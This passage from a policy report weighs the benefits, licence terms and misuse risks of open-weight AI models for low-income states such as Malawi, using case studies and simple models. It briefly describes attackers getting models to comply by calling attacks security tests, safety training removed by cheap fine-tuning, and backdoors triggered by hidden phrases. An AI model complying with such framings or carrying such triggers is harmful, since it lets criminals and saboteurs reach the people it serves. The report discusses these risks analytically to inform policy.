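Dunivin got closer to measuring use by searching 21 million scientific articles for the names of language models. He trained software to separate papers whose authors had used a model from papers that only mentioned one, and it found 157,446 papers since 2023 that had used one. He then looked at papers that relied on a single model family, because these best show which models researchers wanted. Open models accounted for 44.0% of them in the first half of 2026.

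Papers with a lead or last author at a Chinese institution were much more likely to use a Chinese open model than papers with no apparent link to China (37.1% against 9.2%, adjusted for date and field). But they were slightly less likely to use other open models. Dunivin concludes that researchers chose particular suppliers for reasons such as price, performance and language, and that openness itself mattered little. A scientist outside China who moves from GPT to Qwen still ends up depending on a large foreign company.

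The 37.1% and 9.2% figures may be quite inaccurate because many papers lacked information about their authors' countries. Only 39.5% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen had this information. The comparison is also about links to China rather than national income, so it adds little to the earlier finding that researchers in the Global South have become more reliant on APIs.

### How developers profit from free weights

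Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, tried to work out whether openness pays for itself. They built an economic model in which developers choose how open to be and other companies choose which AI model to build on, then fitted it to data from Hugging Face. They estimated that the short-term benefits of openness covered less than half of its immediate costs. If this is right, developers who publish weights are mostly investing in a later advantage.

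A developer can earn some money straight away by selling hosted access to the model it released, but this seems to be a hard business because other companies can host the model without having paid to train it. Nagle and Yue calculate that in the week of 14 September 2025, DeepSeek's models brought in about $76,000 through OpenRouter, while Anthropic's brought in $2.7 million. Some or all of the $76,000 may have gone to other companies, since American hosts such as Together AI can also offer DeepSeek's models. Alibaba is in a better position because it also runs a cloud business, and customers who like its Qwen models may rent its servers to run them.

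Free weights also get a developer into markets where it has no sales staff or reputation. Zhipu published its models for this reason. The income comes later, from users who pay for hosting or a stronger closed model. A poor country is probably worth little to the developer at first, but serving it costs almost nothing if people there download the weights.

After an open release, outsiders improve the model without pay. They compress it to fit cheaper computers, write software for it and adapt it to new languages. If SEA-LION's team finds a better way to train Qwen on Thai, Alibaba can read about it and use it. The team benefits too, but only Alibaba can put the improvement into the next version of Qwen.

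Finally, a free model can hurt a competitor. In the dollar example, the closed developer loses 35 cents that it might have spent on training its next model. The open developer doesn't receive that money, but it may find it easier to catch up. Nagle and Yue think cheap open models probably also hold down the prices of closed ones, although they can't rule out other explanations. If they are right, even a ministry that uses only closed models benefits from open release through lower prices.

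### Sharing profits instead

AI companies could also pay countries directly. Dennis and colleagues point out that AI's gains could go mainly to the owners of capital rather than to workers, a problem that cheap models would do little to fix. For example, a Malawian who loses a data-entry job to AI needs an income more than cheaper access to AI models.

The Windfall Clause is a proposal for AI companies to pledge now, before anyone knows which of them will succeed, to give away part of their profits if these ever become extraordinarily large. The pledge costs a company little unless its profits reach that level, which should make it easier to accept than an ordinary tax. But because payment depends on such profits, poor countries might wait many years and receive nothing.

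Its value to a recipient state depends on four numbers:

**yearly payment = pledged rate × profit above the threshold × country's share of the fund × fraction actually paid**

Suppose one company has pledged 1% of its profit above $100 billion and makes $200 billion. It owes $1 billion. If the fund divides this equally among 700 million people in low-income countries, a country of 20 million gets about $29 million a year, or $1.43 per person.

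To compare this with open release, suppose the same country accounts for 0.01% of world spending on access to models, which is probably generous for a low-income country. Its share of the savings that Nagle and Yue estimated would be small. Some services might also not exist without open weights, so the table includes 20 of them, each giving 12,000 answers a day, as Kenya's PROMPTS does, and assumes that each answer is worth 10 cents more than it costs.

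| Route and assumptions | Yearly gain |
|---|---|
| Open models: savings achieved in 2025 | $35,000 to $123,000 |
| Open models: further savings if everyone had switched | $2.5 million |
| Open models: 20 services that would not otherwise exist | $8.8 million |
| Windfall pledge: equal payment per person | $29 million |
| Windfall pledge: the same, but half paid | $14 million |
| Windfall pledge: shared in proportion to AI spending | $100,000 |
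| Windfall pledge: no profits above the threshold | $0 |

Open release delivers more today, since its benefits have started and the pledge pays nothing until a company has signed it and made enough money. A working pledge would probably deliver more to a low-income country if the fund divided the money by population. If the fund divided it by AI spending instead, the country would get about $100,000, roughly what it may already save through open models. The comparison depends almost as much on the value of each answer the models give. If an answer were worth $1 instead of 10 cents, seven services would be worth more than the $29 million, but nobody has measured what such answers are worth to a nurse or a pregnant woman.

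Cash is also more flexible. The country could spend $29 million on nurses, or on the servers and staff that make free weights useful, so it would gain most from having both cash and open weights. But the two partly conflict, because open models that push down prices leave closed developers with less profit to share. Chip makers and cloud companies get paid whichever model people use, so a windfall pledge that covered only model developers could miss much of the money.

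## Do the licences give recipient states the freedom that the equity claim assumes?

In the dollar example, a developer that publishes its weights earns nothing when other companies host them. Moonshot AI has partly changed that for Kimi K3 by requiring large hosting companies to sign an agreement before they sell access to the model. Moonshot can presumably charge them a fee. The requirement also matters for the fairness argument, which assumes that nobody needs a company's permission. The licences of Kimi K3 and three other well-known models let a health ministry do nearly everything it would want, but the companies that serve the ministry may have less freedom.

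### What a licence permits

A ministry that has downloaded a model can run it, but its legal permission to do so comes from the licence. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma explain in *Unbundling AI Openness* that copyright law automatically gives people who write software the exclusive right to copy, change and distribute it. A licence grants some of those rights in advance to anyone who accepts its conditions. Those conditions still apply after the download, and they determine whether the ministry may fine-tune the model, pass it to a local firm, or let that firm charge for a service.

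It is unclear whether copyright covers weights, since a computer calculates them and nobody writes them. A developer interviewed by Stinckwich and colleagues thought they did not fit squarely into copyright or European database law. If a court agreed that neither applied, a licence might bind only the people who had accepted it as a contract. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) is worded to cover this case, because it states that anyone who clicks "I Accept" or uses the model agrees to its terms. The ministry's lawyers would probably advise it to follow those terms.

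Programmers call the simplest licences permissive. The MIT licence lets people use, change and sell the software "without restriction" if they keep the copyright notice. Moonshot used this wording for Kimi K2 in its *Modified MIT License* (2025), adding only that very large businesses had to display the model's name. Apache 2.0 is longer and requires people who pass on a changed version to note their changes. It also includes a patent permission that PhyseaWiki, a reference site, quotes as "perpetual" and "irrevocable". Tencent (2026) released its Hy3 model under Apache 2.0 in July 2026. *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports that Meta released Muse Glimmer under the same licence in August.

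Other developers write their own terms. Meta also attaches a separate list of forbidden uses, the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*.

| Term | Hy3 and Muse Glimmer (Apache 2.0) | Kimi K3 | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | Allowed | Allowed, but hosting businesses with over $20 million in yearly revenue need an agreement | Allowed |
| Limit on users | None | None | Companies with over 700 million monthly users at the model's release need Meta's permission |
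| Excluded territories | None | None | Companies and individuals based in the EU, for multimodal models |
| Forbidden uses | None listed | Illegal uses | A long list, including military use and running critical infrastructure |
| Naming duties | Keep notices | Display "Kimi K3" in products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | Display "Built with Llama" and start the names of derived models with "Llama" |
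| Termination | Patent permission ends for users who sue over patents in the model | No clause | After a breach, or if the user sues over intellectual property in the model |
| Governing law | None stated | None stated | California |

Llama 4 is no longer a leading model, but Nigerian and Kenyan teams have built on earlier Llama models released under similar licence terms. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License*, for instance, has the same limit of 700 million users as Llama 4's licence.

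### What the conditions mean for a ministry and its suppliers

Moonshot exempts internal use from its thresholds, so the ministry can run Kimi K3 for its own staff. A text-message service for patients isn't internal use, because people outside the ministry receive the model's answers. But the ministry isn't selling anything, and Moonshot's definition of a hosting business excludes products that only use the model for specific features.

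A local cloud company could have more trouble. Suppose it earns $25 million a year, mostly from phone and internet services, and wants to earn another $200,000 a year by renting out Kimi K3. Moonshot counts the total revenue of the company and its affiliates, so the company would need an agreement with Moonshot for a service that brought in less than 1% of its sales. According to the technology blog Interconnected, almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds the threshold. If the state owned the cloud company, it might also be unclear whether the ministry was an affiliate, because Moonshot doesn't define the word.

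The agreements may also keep prices high. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven companies offering the model through OpenRouter on the day Moonshot published its weights. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. With so little price competition, a ministry renting Kimi K3 may save less than it would with a model under Apache 2.0. One day's prices are weak evidence, though, and Moonshot may keep publishing weights because of the fee. The OECD notes that restrictive licences can encourage investment in new models. If Moonshot would otherwise keep its next model closed, a ministry should prefer the licence.

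Some developers are tightening their licences while others are loosening them. Moonshot tightened its terms between Kimi K2 and K3, and BestHub, an industry website, reports that the Chinese company MiniMax requires written permission for any commercial use of its M2.7 model. Meta has moved from its own licence to Apache 2.0. Tencent removed the geographical limits it had placed on the preview of Hy3, according to VentureBeat's *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size*. A ministry therefore needs to read the licence again whenever it changes models, even if it stays with the same developer.

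Meta's Llama 4 terms hardly affect local cloud companies but could cause problems for governments. An energy ministry that used the model to help run the electricity grid would break the ban on operating critical infrastructure. Meta also forbids the unlicensed practice of medicine, but a health ministry can presumably authorise its own service. Users must comply with trade laws, so American sanctions could leave a whole country without lawful access. Users must also cover Meta's costs if a third party sues over their use of the model. Many finance ministries would not let a health ministry make such an open-ended promise.

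None of the territorial exclusions in these licences is aimed at poor countries. Tencent (2025) excluded the European Union, Britain and South Korea from the licence for its HunyuanImage 3.0 model, probably to avoid their regulations. But an exclusion can affect countries it doesn't name. If Malawi hired a Dutch company to adapt a multimodal Llama 4 model, the licence would give the company no right to do the work.

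### Open source and digital public goods

In October 2024, the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that approves software licences, published a pass-or-fail definition that distinguishes open-source AI from open-weight AI. To meet it, a developer must publish the weights, the code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but need not publish all the data. Anyone must also be free to use, study, change and share the system for any purpose without asking permission.

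Kimi K3 is not open source because some businesses need Moonshot's permission, and Willison gives Moonshot credit for calling it "open weight" instead. Llama 4 is not open source because Meta forbids some uses. The OSAI Index (2025), which rates models' openness, also found no datasheet for Llama 4's training data. Hugging Face called Muse Glimmer "open source", but *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) quotes a more careful assessment from Amanda Brock, head of the industry body OpenUK, who said that Meta had used a true open-source licence but had released only the weights, without the training data or code. Tencent's announcement of Hy3 doesn't offer the training data or code either, so its Apache licence is not enough to make it open-source AI.

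When the Open Source Initiative tested its definition of open source AI in 2024, the models that met it included OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, Pythia from the research group EleutherAI, and Google's T5. These models were already well behind the leading ones.

Without the training data, a ministry can't remove bad medical advice from it and retrain the model, but it could rarely afford to do that anyway. Not knowing what the data contains is a bigger problem. In Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, Meta lists its sources as public data, licensed data and information from its own products, including public Instagram and Facebook posts. The ministry can't tell from this how much Chichewa text the model was trained on, or whether its medical knowledge comes from outdated guidelines. It also can't tell whether the training data included the questions in a published medical test,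 which would inflate the model's score. Local doctors could solve that last problem fairly cheaply by writing new questions.

The Digital Public Goods Standard tests more than openness. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, a UN-backed body, applies nine requirements:

- relevance to the UN's development goals
- an approved open licence
- clear ownership
- independence from closed components
- documentation
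- a way to export data
- compliance with privacy and other laws
- use of open standards and good practice
- design that anticipates and prevents harm

An advisory group recommended adopting the Open Source Initiative's definition for AI models. It would accept samples, synthetic data or controlled access where a developer can't publish all its training data. The Alliance had approved 241 digital public goods by the start of 2026. The few applications for AI systems had stalled over unresolved questions about training data and evidence that the systems would do no harm.

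A clinic doesn't need a model that meets either standard. Muse Glimmer fails the definition of open-source AI, but a ministry can use it, change it and give it away without asking Meta. That is most of the freedom the equity claim assumes. Stinckwich and colleagues asked 37 experts what matters in a digital public good, and access without interference from third parties scored highest, at 4.70 out of 5. Being free of charge scored an average of 4.03, but experts from countries less prepared for AI rated it much higher than other experts did.

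### Whether permission can end

Some developers can end a ministry's right to use a model it has downloaded, even though they can't delete the file from its server. Apache 2.0 describes its copyright and patent permissions as perpetual and irrevocable. Neither word appears in the MIT licence or in Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3. A court would probably be reluctant to let a developer withdraw permission from people who had relied on it and followed the conditions, but that isn't guaranteed.

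Meta can end a Llama 4 licence if the user breaks any of its terms, and the user must then delete the model. The licence also ends automatically if the user sues Meta or anyone else, claiming that Llama 4 or its outputs infringe the user's intellectual property. If Malawi's government discovered that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the government's archive of Chichewa recordings and sued for infringement, its clinics would lose the right to use the model on the day the case was filed.

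Meta would struggle to enforce these terms against a ministry, because it can't see what runs on the ministry's own server. Suing a foreign government over a health service would also be slow and embarrassing. Some builders seem to have overlooked the terms already. According to PhyseaWiki, anyone who trains a model from Llama 3.1 has to start its name with "Llama", but HelpMum called its pregnancy model MamaBot-Llama. If HelpMum distributes the model without a separate agreement, it has probably broken the licence, though Meta seems unlikely to sue a maternal health organisation over a model's name.

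A start-up has more reason to worry, mainly because its investors' and customers' lawyers are likely to check its licences before they invest or sign a contract, and vague terms slow that down. Duan (2025), in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, asked what it meant for a product to "use" Kimi K2. If someone cleans a dataset with Kimi and then trains another model on it, it is unclear whether the naming duty applies to that model. Duan called the spread of modified licences a "quagmire of legal noncompliance". Stinckwich and colleagues also say that governments want legal clarity and are therefore cautious about developers' own licences. An unmodified Apache or MIT licence avoids most of this legal checking.

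### Community data

Open terms can work against poorer countries when they supply the data. Suppose a Ugandan university publishes 500 hours of Acholi speech under a licence that requires only credit. A foreign company can then train a voice assistant on the recordings and sell it to Ugandans without paying the university.

Two African licences are meant to prevent this. Legal scholars at the University of Pretoria wrote the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL), and the South African company Lelapa AI developed the Esethu licence alongside a collection of isiXhosa speech. Stinckwich and colleagues explain that such licences allow people to use the data but add duties, such as sharing benefits or protecting the community, or set different terms for users in rich and developing countries. A researcher in Kampala might use the Acholi recordings for free, while a company in California would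 have to pay or offer something else in return.

Critics object that such data is not open. The Open Source Initiative's rules for software licences forbid discrimination against groups of people or kinds of use, and many advocates of open data accept the same principle. One developer told Stinckwich and colleagues that people should never have to consult a rights holder before using open work. The developer argued that even a condition as reasonable as "don't break the law" makes users ask which law the owner means.

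Charging for the recordings can also keep Acholi out of some products. Suppose 20 foreign companies would use the Acholi recordings if they were free, but only four will pay the university's fee of $5,000. The university gets $20,000, enough for 400 more hours of speech at $50 an hour, but the other 16 companies leave Acholi out of their products. Acholi speakers are better off only if the new recordings are worth more to them than Acholi support in those 16 products would have been. Some companies might also take the recordings without paying, and the university would have trouble catching them because most developers keep their training data secret.

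Richer users have to pay under both NOODL and Moonshot's licence, so people who support NOODL because it is fair can't reject Moonshot's licence merely because it isn't open. A better objection is that Moonshot keeps the fees itself and applies the same $20 million threshold to a Malawian telecoms company as to Amazon.

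## What risks do released models bring to states with weak institutions?

Kimi K3's licence forbids illegal uses, but a fraudster who has downloaded the weights can ignore it, and Moonshot would probably never know. The damage then depends on how well banks, police, courts and security teams can stop the fraud or remedy its effects. This ability varies greatly between countries, so the same release can do more harm where these institutions are weak.

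Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, divide harm into three steps. Someone uses AI in a harmful way, the attempt succeeds, and the success has further effects. A society can make the attempt harder or riskier, stop it from succeeding, or limit the damage afterwards. Weakness at each step multiplies the loss, as in this invented example of the same wave of fraud in two countries:

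| | Strong institutions | Weak institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted frauds | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share that succeed | 2% | 5% |
| Amount taken each time | $200 | $200 |
| Share of the money that victims never recover | 50% | 90% |
| **Lasting loss** | **$2,000** | **$9,000** |

If a new model doubled the number of attempts, it would cost the first country another $2,000 and the second another $9,000.

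Tse and colleagues apply this reasoning to the decision to publish. The same model can pose an acceptable risk in one society and an unacceptable risk in another, depending on how much harm each can absorb. But a developer publishes the same file everywhere at once. If it judges the risk by how well American or Chinese banks would cope, it will underestimate the danger to Malawi, and if it judges by the weakest country, it may never publish anything.

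Weak institutions don't always lead to more harm, because a country with few online services gives attackers less to break into. Many of the governments hit by AI-enabled attacks in November 2026 were rich, and Canada, Czechia and the European Commission all took services offline. Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) reports that Canada's foreign ministry discovered a breach of its export-permit system on 25 November and restored the system on 28 November. Canada could call on a national cyber centre and privacy specialists. A ministry without that help might not notice a breach, and would probably take longer than three days to recover from one.

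### Cyberattacks with open and closed models

In 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team documented an attack that used an open model. According to SC Media's *Novel Russia-linked malware taps LLM for Windows-targeted commands*, hackers used hijacked email accounts to send malware called LameHug in messages that appeared to come from ministry officials. The malware used Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Coder to write commands that searched Windows computers and copied documents. The Ukrainian team attributed the attack to APT28, a Russian state group. It did not say how well the AI-written commands worked, so the case shows that attackers use open models but not that the model helped them much.

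A larger set of attacks involves ARTEX, a free program for testing network security. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* says attackers have used it for real break-ins since at least August 2026. ARTEX directs AI agents through an attack but has no model of its own, so the attacker has to connect one. The FBI found that attackers mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash models, which were cheap and didn't refuse if the attacker described the work as a security test. Some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours. ARTEX is especially good at finding flaws in neglected systems, such as old services and supplier portals. A poor ministry probably has many such systems and may have nobody on duty at night.

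Reports of the damage vary. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* describes a Chinese espionage group that used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries and broke into at least nine. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* says the same group breached about 140 targets in 11 days. These figures don't show how many victims were in poorer countries.

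It is also unclear how much the publication of DeepSeek's weights contributed, because the attackers may have used the cheap hosted access that DeepSeek sells. Attackers who steal access to AI services don't need public weights either. In one campaign that Amazon found, described by The Vanguard USA, ARTEX agents stole other customers' keys to AI services and used them to pay for the search for more keys.

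Hackers have also used closed models against developing countries. A Russia-linked group used Claude to attack more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe. It also broke into a North African government's technology agency and stole identity data on 300,000 citizens, according to TechCentral.ie's *Russian hackers used Claude AI to automate cyberattacks on Europe and Ukraine*. The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine* reports that the group took control of the agency's central account server. A Chinese group used Google's hosted Gemini to collect information about individual targets in Pakistan (ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*).

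Google disabled the accounts and other assets linked to the Chinese group, which DeepSeek could not do to someone running a downloaded copy of its model. But a provider's ability to monitor its users doesn't guarantee that it will stop them quickly. The campaign that used Claude ran from December 2025 to August 2026.

### Fraud, sexual images and political fakes

Cases of AI-assisted scams, blackmail and fake intimate images are well documented, but Bengio and colleagues say there is little systematic data on how common or severe they are. According to *STRIKE* (2026), a classification of cybercrimes, ready-made open-source tools are helping deepfake fraud develop and making it harder to detect. In one ARTEX campaign, attackers used live deepfakes to try to pass identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. Tse and colleagues say a company hosting a model can put a hidden mark in all of the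 model's output, but someone running their own copy can leave the mark out. Without the mark, a bank in Malawi would have less help telling whether a customer's voice was real.

Open models are most clearly responsible for harm from sexual images. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) calls them a key driver of non-consensual AI-made intimate images and of child sexual abuse material. The intimate images mostly depict women and girls, who suffer psychological, financial and reputational harm. The paper argues that other measures could greatly reduce the abuse without a ban on powerful open models, and it doesn't conclude that open models do more harm than good. These images come from image and video models, so withholding a language model such as DeepSeek's would not help the victims. Victims will presumably find it harder to get an image removed where local police have no digital investigators and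 no moderator reads their language.

The danger from political deepfakes in poorer countries is closer to a forecast. Bernardi and colleagues describe how a fake recording could mislead voters about a candidate or about when to vote, and how a politician could dismiss a genuine recording as fake once people know that fakes are common. They don't say how likely this is. As a last resort, they suggest holding the election again, and they list Malawi among the countries that have done so. Malawi's courts had annulled the 2019 presidential election over irregularities unrelated to AI. Income alone is a poor guide to which harms a country can handle, since a country can evidently have a strong court and a weak cyber response team.

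### Faults that a ministry can't find

The ministry's own model could also harm people. HelpMum's doctors checked their models on 200 questions. If the ministry's model gave dangerous advice in one of every 1,000 answers, a test of that size would have only an 18% chance of including any dangerous answers (1 − 0.999^200). In a service that answers 12,000 questions a day, as Kenya's PROMPTS does, it would give dangerous advice about 12 times a day.

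An English test would miss a fault that appeared only in Chichewa, and Brookings notes that developers test even their multilingual models mostly in English. Local researchers could test in their own languages, but they have little computing equipment. In a survey of data scientists on Zindi, an African platform, 1% had their own graphics processors and 4% paid to use them in the cloud. The other 95% relied on ordinary laptops or free online tools.

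Someone might also deliberately give a model a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, such as a name or an odd phrase. A tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to find the backdoor. Tse and colleagues say that developers should test for tampering, including backdoors, and that auditors need full access to the weights. This favours open models, because the ministry can't examine a closed model's weights at all, while a university or a foreign government's testers can examine a published model and warn everyone who uses it.

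Faults are harder to repair in an open model because each ministry has to install the corrected version itself, whereas the provider of a closed model can fix a fault for all its customers at once. If the health, tax and education ministries had all built on the same model, they might all have the same fault. Fine-tuning can also add new faults. Tse and colleagues report that even harmless training examples can weaken a model's refusals, so a ministry that trained a model on its clinic notes would have to repeat its safety tests.

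Ordinary faults, like those in HelpMum's vaccine model, are already documented, but hidden sabotage of a public service is also a possibility to prepare for.

### A release that no government can refuse

Malawi's government can turn down a negotiated transfer if it thinks the risks too great, but it can't turn down a release. Even if it forbade its ministries to use a model or banned downloads, a fraudster in another country could still use the model against Malawians.

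A release can leave a state with weak institutions worse off even if it does more good than harm overall. Suppose a model brings the world $10 billion in benefits and $4 billion in losses. Malawi gets 0.01% of the benefits, or $1 million, because it has few servers. It suffers 0.05% of the losses, or $2 million, because its banks and police are less able to stop fraud. The world is $6 billion better off and Malawi is $1 million worse off, but nobody has asked for Malawi's consent or owes it compensation.

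The same objection applies less strongly to closed models. The North African government hadn't agreed to the sale of Claude to the people who attacked it, but it could ask Anthropic to close their accounts. Withholding a model also affects countries without their consent. If DeepSeek had kept its weights private, Malawi's clinics might have had to do without a model, and DeepSeek wouldn't have asked Malawi about that either. Governments also don't always represent their people, and some would refuse a release because it might help journalists or the opposition.

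So a lack of consent isn't enough to show that a release is wrong. It does give developers a reason to be more careful about publishing than about withholding, because they can publish a withheld model later but can't take back a published one. In one small example, ARTEX's author removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub in October 2026 because of the attacks, but other people's copies are still spreading.

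### Marginal risk

Defenders of open release reply that critics blame a new model for harm that would have happened anyway. They want to count only the marginal risk:

**marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it**

The marginal risk of a release is the harm expected with it minus the harm expected without it. The harm expected without it includes what attackers would do using a closed model, an older open one or no AI. If fraud costs Malawians $10 million a year and would cost $10.4 million after a release, the marginal risk is $400,000 a year, even if fraudsters switch to the new model for every fraud. Tse and colleagues accept that a model adds very little risk if it only repeats what people can already do cheaply with other tools.

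Small increases can still add up. If ten releases in a row each raised the yearly cost of fraud by 4%, it would grow from $10 million to $14.8 million, even though each release would look harmless compared with the one before.

The marginal risk also depends on the country. The first model to write fluent Chichewa would add almost nothing to fraud in Britain, but it might add a lot in Malawi, because clumsy Chichewa had been a sign that a message was fake. The same fluency would make the model useful to a Malawian clinic. Tse and colleagues say that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools, so there is little basis for estimating the marginal risk in Malawi.

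Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restriction can even make matters worse. He thinks people who can't get a model legitimately will turn to unapproved tools and providers with less oversight. In a survey he cites, 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or knew that employees were using AI tools their organisation had banned. But office workers breaking company rules are weak evidence of how criminals would behave. Gomes also limits his claim to restriction "without governed alternatives", so it applies less to a supplier that offers cheap, supervised access.

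He has a better point about safeguards. In an experiment he describes, researchers undid the safety training of an OpenAI model even though its weights were private. They used the company's own fine-tuning service, with ten examples and at a cost of less than $0.20.

Open models may also help defenders, as GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face when closed models refused to analyse the attack on it. Nvidia cited this case when it launched an alliance to promote open security tools. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the general claim that open models help defenders, saying that open access seems at least as likely to help attackers where they have a strong advantage, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026). Both companies have a commercial interest in the question, since Anthropic sells closed models and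 Nvidia sells the chips that run open ones.

### Who does withholding delay?

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turns this disagreement into a mathematical model. A planner who cares about everyone's welfare has a powerful AI model and can do one of four things with it:

- offer only controlled access, such as hosting
- give chosen defenders an early copy, then publish the weights
- publish the weights at once, with safeguards
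- publish the weights at once, with almost no safeguards

If the planner withholds the weights, sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders both look for a substitute. They might steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary, or wait for a rival to publish something similar. Commey assumes that each group succeeds at a constant rate, so its average wait is one divided by that rate. His baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years. Withholding therefore leaves defenders without the capability for about four and a half months longer, on average, than the attackers it is meant to stop.

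Commey assumed these waiting times. He calls his values illustrative and says nobody has measured the real waiting times. If defenders found substitutes faster than attackers, withholding would give defenders the advantage.

The table shows how much a release would change access after one year at his baseline rates. Casual attackers, such as small-time fraudsters, barely look for substitutes, so their rate is close to zero.

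| Group | Chance of having a substitute after a year of withholding | Increase if the planner had released the model |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 61% | 39 percentage points |
| Defenders | 50% | 50 percentage points |
| Casual attackers | About 0% | About 100 percentage points |

The first two rows support release because it increases defenders' access more than sophisticated attackers'. The third row can reverse this result if there are many casual attackers or each does a lot of damage, because the harm they cause may then exceed what defenders gain.

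Safeguards are meant to stop casual attackers, who may not know how to remove them. Commey assumes that they prevent 62% of casual misuse and make defenders 13% less effective. The 62% figure may be too optimistic because, as Tse and colleagues point out, a skilled team can remove the safeguards once and publish the result for anyone to download. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* says people have already fine-tuned many open models to perform harmful tasks or to disable their safeguards.

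Commey also subtracts a one-time loss from the value of both kinds of immediate release, because nobody can recall the copies if the model turns out to be more dangerous than expected. If this loss is large enough, controlled access is better no matter how quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes.

At the baseline, where attackers are faster, the best policy is to give defenders early access for 1.72 years and then publish. Immediate release with safeguards is a close second, controlled access is third, and release with almost no safeguards is last. Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of values. Immediate release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, early access in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and release with almost no safeguards in 6.8%. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of cases when casual misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it was in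 the highest. These percentages depend heavily on the ranges he chose, so they are not the probability that each policy is right.

Commey's model adds up welfare for everyone and treats defenders as a single group, so it can't show how release would affect a particular country such as Malawi. A small national agency there would probably take longer than average to find a substitute for a withheld AI model, which strengthens the case for release. But it would also take longer to put a released one to use. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for Kimi K3, which a foreign intelligence service can get much more easily than Malawi's government can. When Commey added delays in putting the AI model to use, immediate safeguarded release did better than early access only if defenders started using it sooner than sophisticated attackers did. Immediate release may therefore do little for the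 countries whose defenders are slowest to use the AI model, even where withholding it would delay defenders more than sophisticated attackers.

### The early-access window

Early access helps if the chosen defenders can protect their systems before sophisticated attackers find a substitute and before the weights become public. Commey gives the chance of this as:

**chance = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))**

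μ is the rate at which a chosen defender gets protection working, λ is the rate at which sophisticated attackers find a substitute, τ is the window's length in years, and e is a constant, about 2.718. The first part of the formula is the chance that the defender beats the attackers if there is no deadline. The second is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

Suppose defenders need six months on average, so μ is 2 a year. With λ at 0.95 and a window of half a year, the chance that defenders finish first within that window is (2/2.95) × (1 − e^(−1.475)) = 0.678 × 0.771, or about 52%. There is a 25% chance that attackers finish first and a 23% chance that neither side has finished when the weights become public.

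| Defender's average time to deploy protection | Half-year window | One-year window | No deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 months (μ = 2.5, Commey's baseline) | 60% | 70% | 72% |
| 6 months (μ = 2) | 52% | 64% | 68% |
| 2 years (μ = 0.5) | 18% | 26% | 34% |

A slow agency would probably fail even with unlimited time, because the attackers would usually find a substitute first.

Developers who give selected defenders early access to a model might not include agencies in recipient states. A form of early access already exists. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 before it published the weights. Developers have good reason to start with big software companies, because one fix to a widely used program protects everyone who installs the fix. Malawi would also benefit if its government staff kept their software up to date, but these fixes would not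 protect a tax portal written by a local firm.

The little evidence available suggests that an African agency would have trouble being selected for early access for cyber defence. The cancelled US rule on exporting model weights made exceptions for 18 allies, none of them African. Sienka Dounia, an African AI safety researcher interviewed for the Brookings essay, said that his requests for access to models met with scepticism. Neither case concerned early access for cyber defence.

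For an agency that isn't on the early-access list, a half-year window only delays the model's release. An agreement could reserve places on the list for recipient states, but an agency that needs two years to deploy protection would still have only an 18% chance of finishing in time, so it would need engineers as well as the early copy.

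## Which safety conditions can a negotiated transfer carry?

An agreement could give a small cyber agency engineers and an early copy of a model, and the supplier state would probably want safety conditions in return. Suppose a supplier similarly offers Malawi's health ministry a strong unpublished model to advise nurses. The table lists the conditions the supplier might attach, with a possible check and penalty for each.

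| Condition | How to check it | What could follow a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Screening users: only registered nurses get accounts | Compare a sample of accounts with the nursing register | The ministry closes the accounts and rechecks the rest |
| Limits on purpose: clinical advice only | Review a sample of requests | The office that misused the model loses access |
| Monitoring for misuse | Send harmless test requests that the filter should catch | The supplier takes over the monitoring |
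| Incident reporting: serious faults within three days | Compare reports with logs and clinic complaints | An outside audit, at the ministry's expense |
| Security for the weights | Hire testers to try to break in | The supplier moves the model back to its own computers |
| No onward transfer | Count the machines that run the model, and search for copies elsewhere | Supply ends, but nobody can recover the copy |
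| Inspection | Visit the server room at short notice | The supplier treats a refusal as a breach and withholds new versions |
| Updates: the ministry installs corrections within two weeks | The server reports its version | The old version stops working |
| Suspension: only for listed reasons, usually after notice | An independent panel reviews the supplier's reasons | The supplier restores access and pays compensation |

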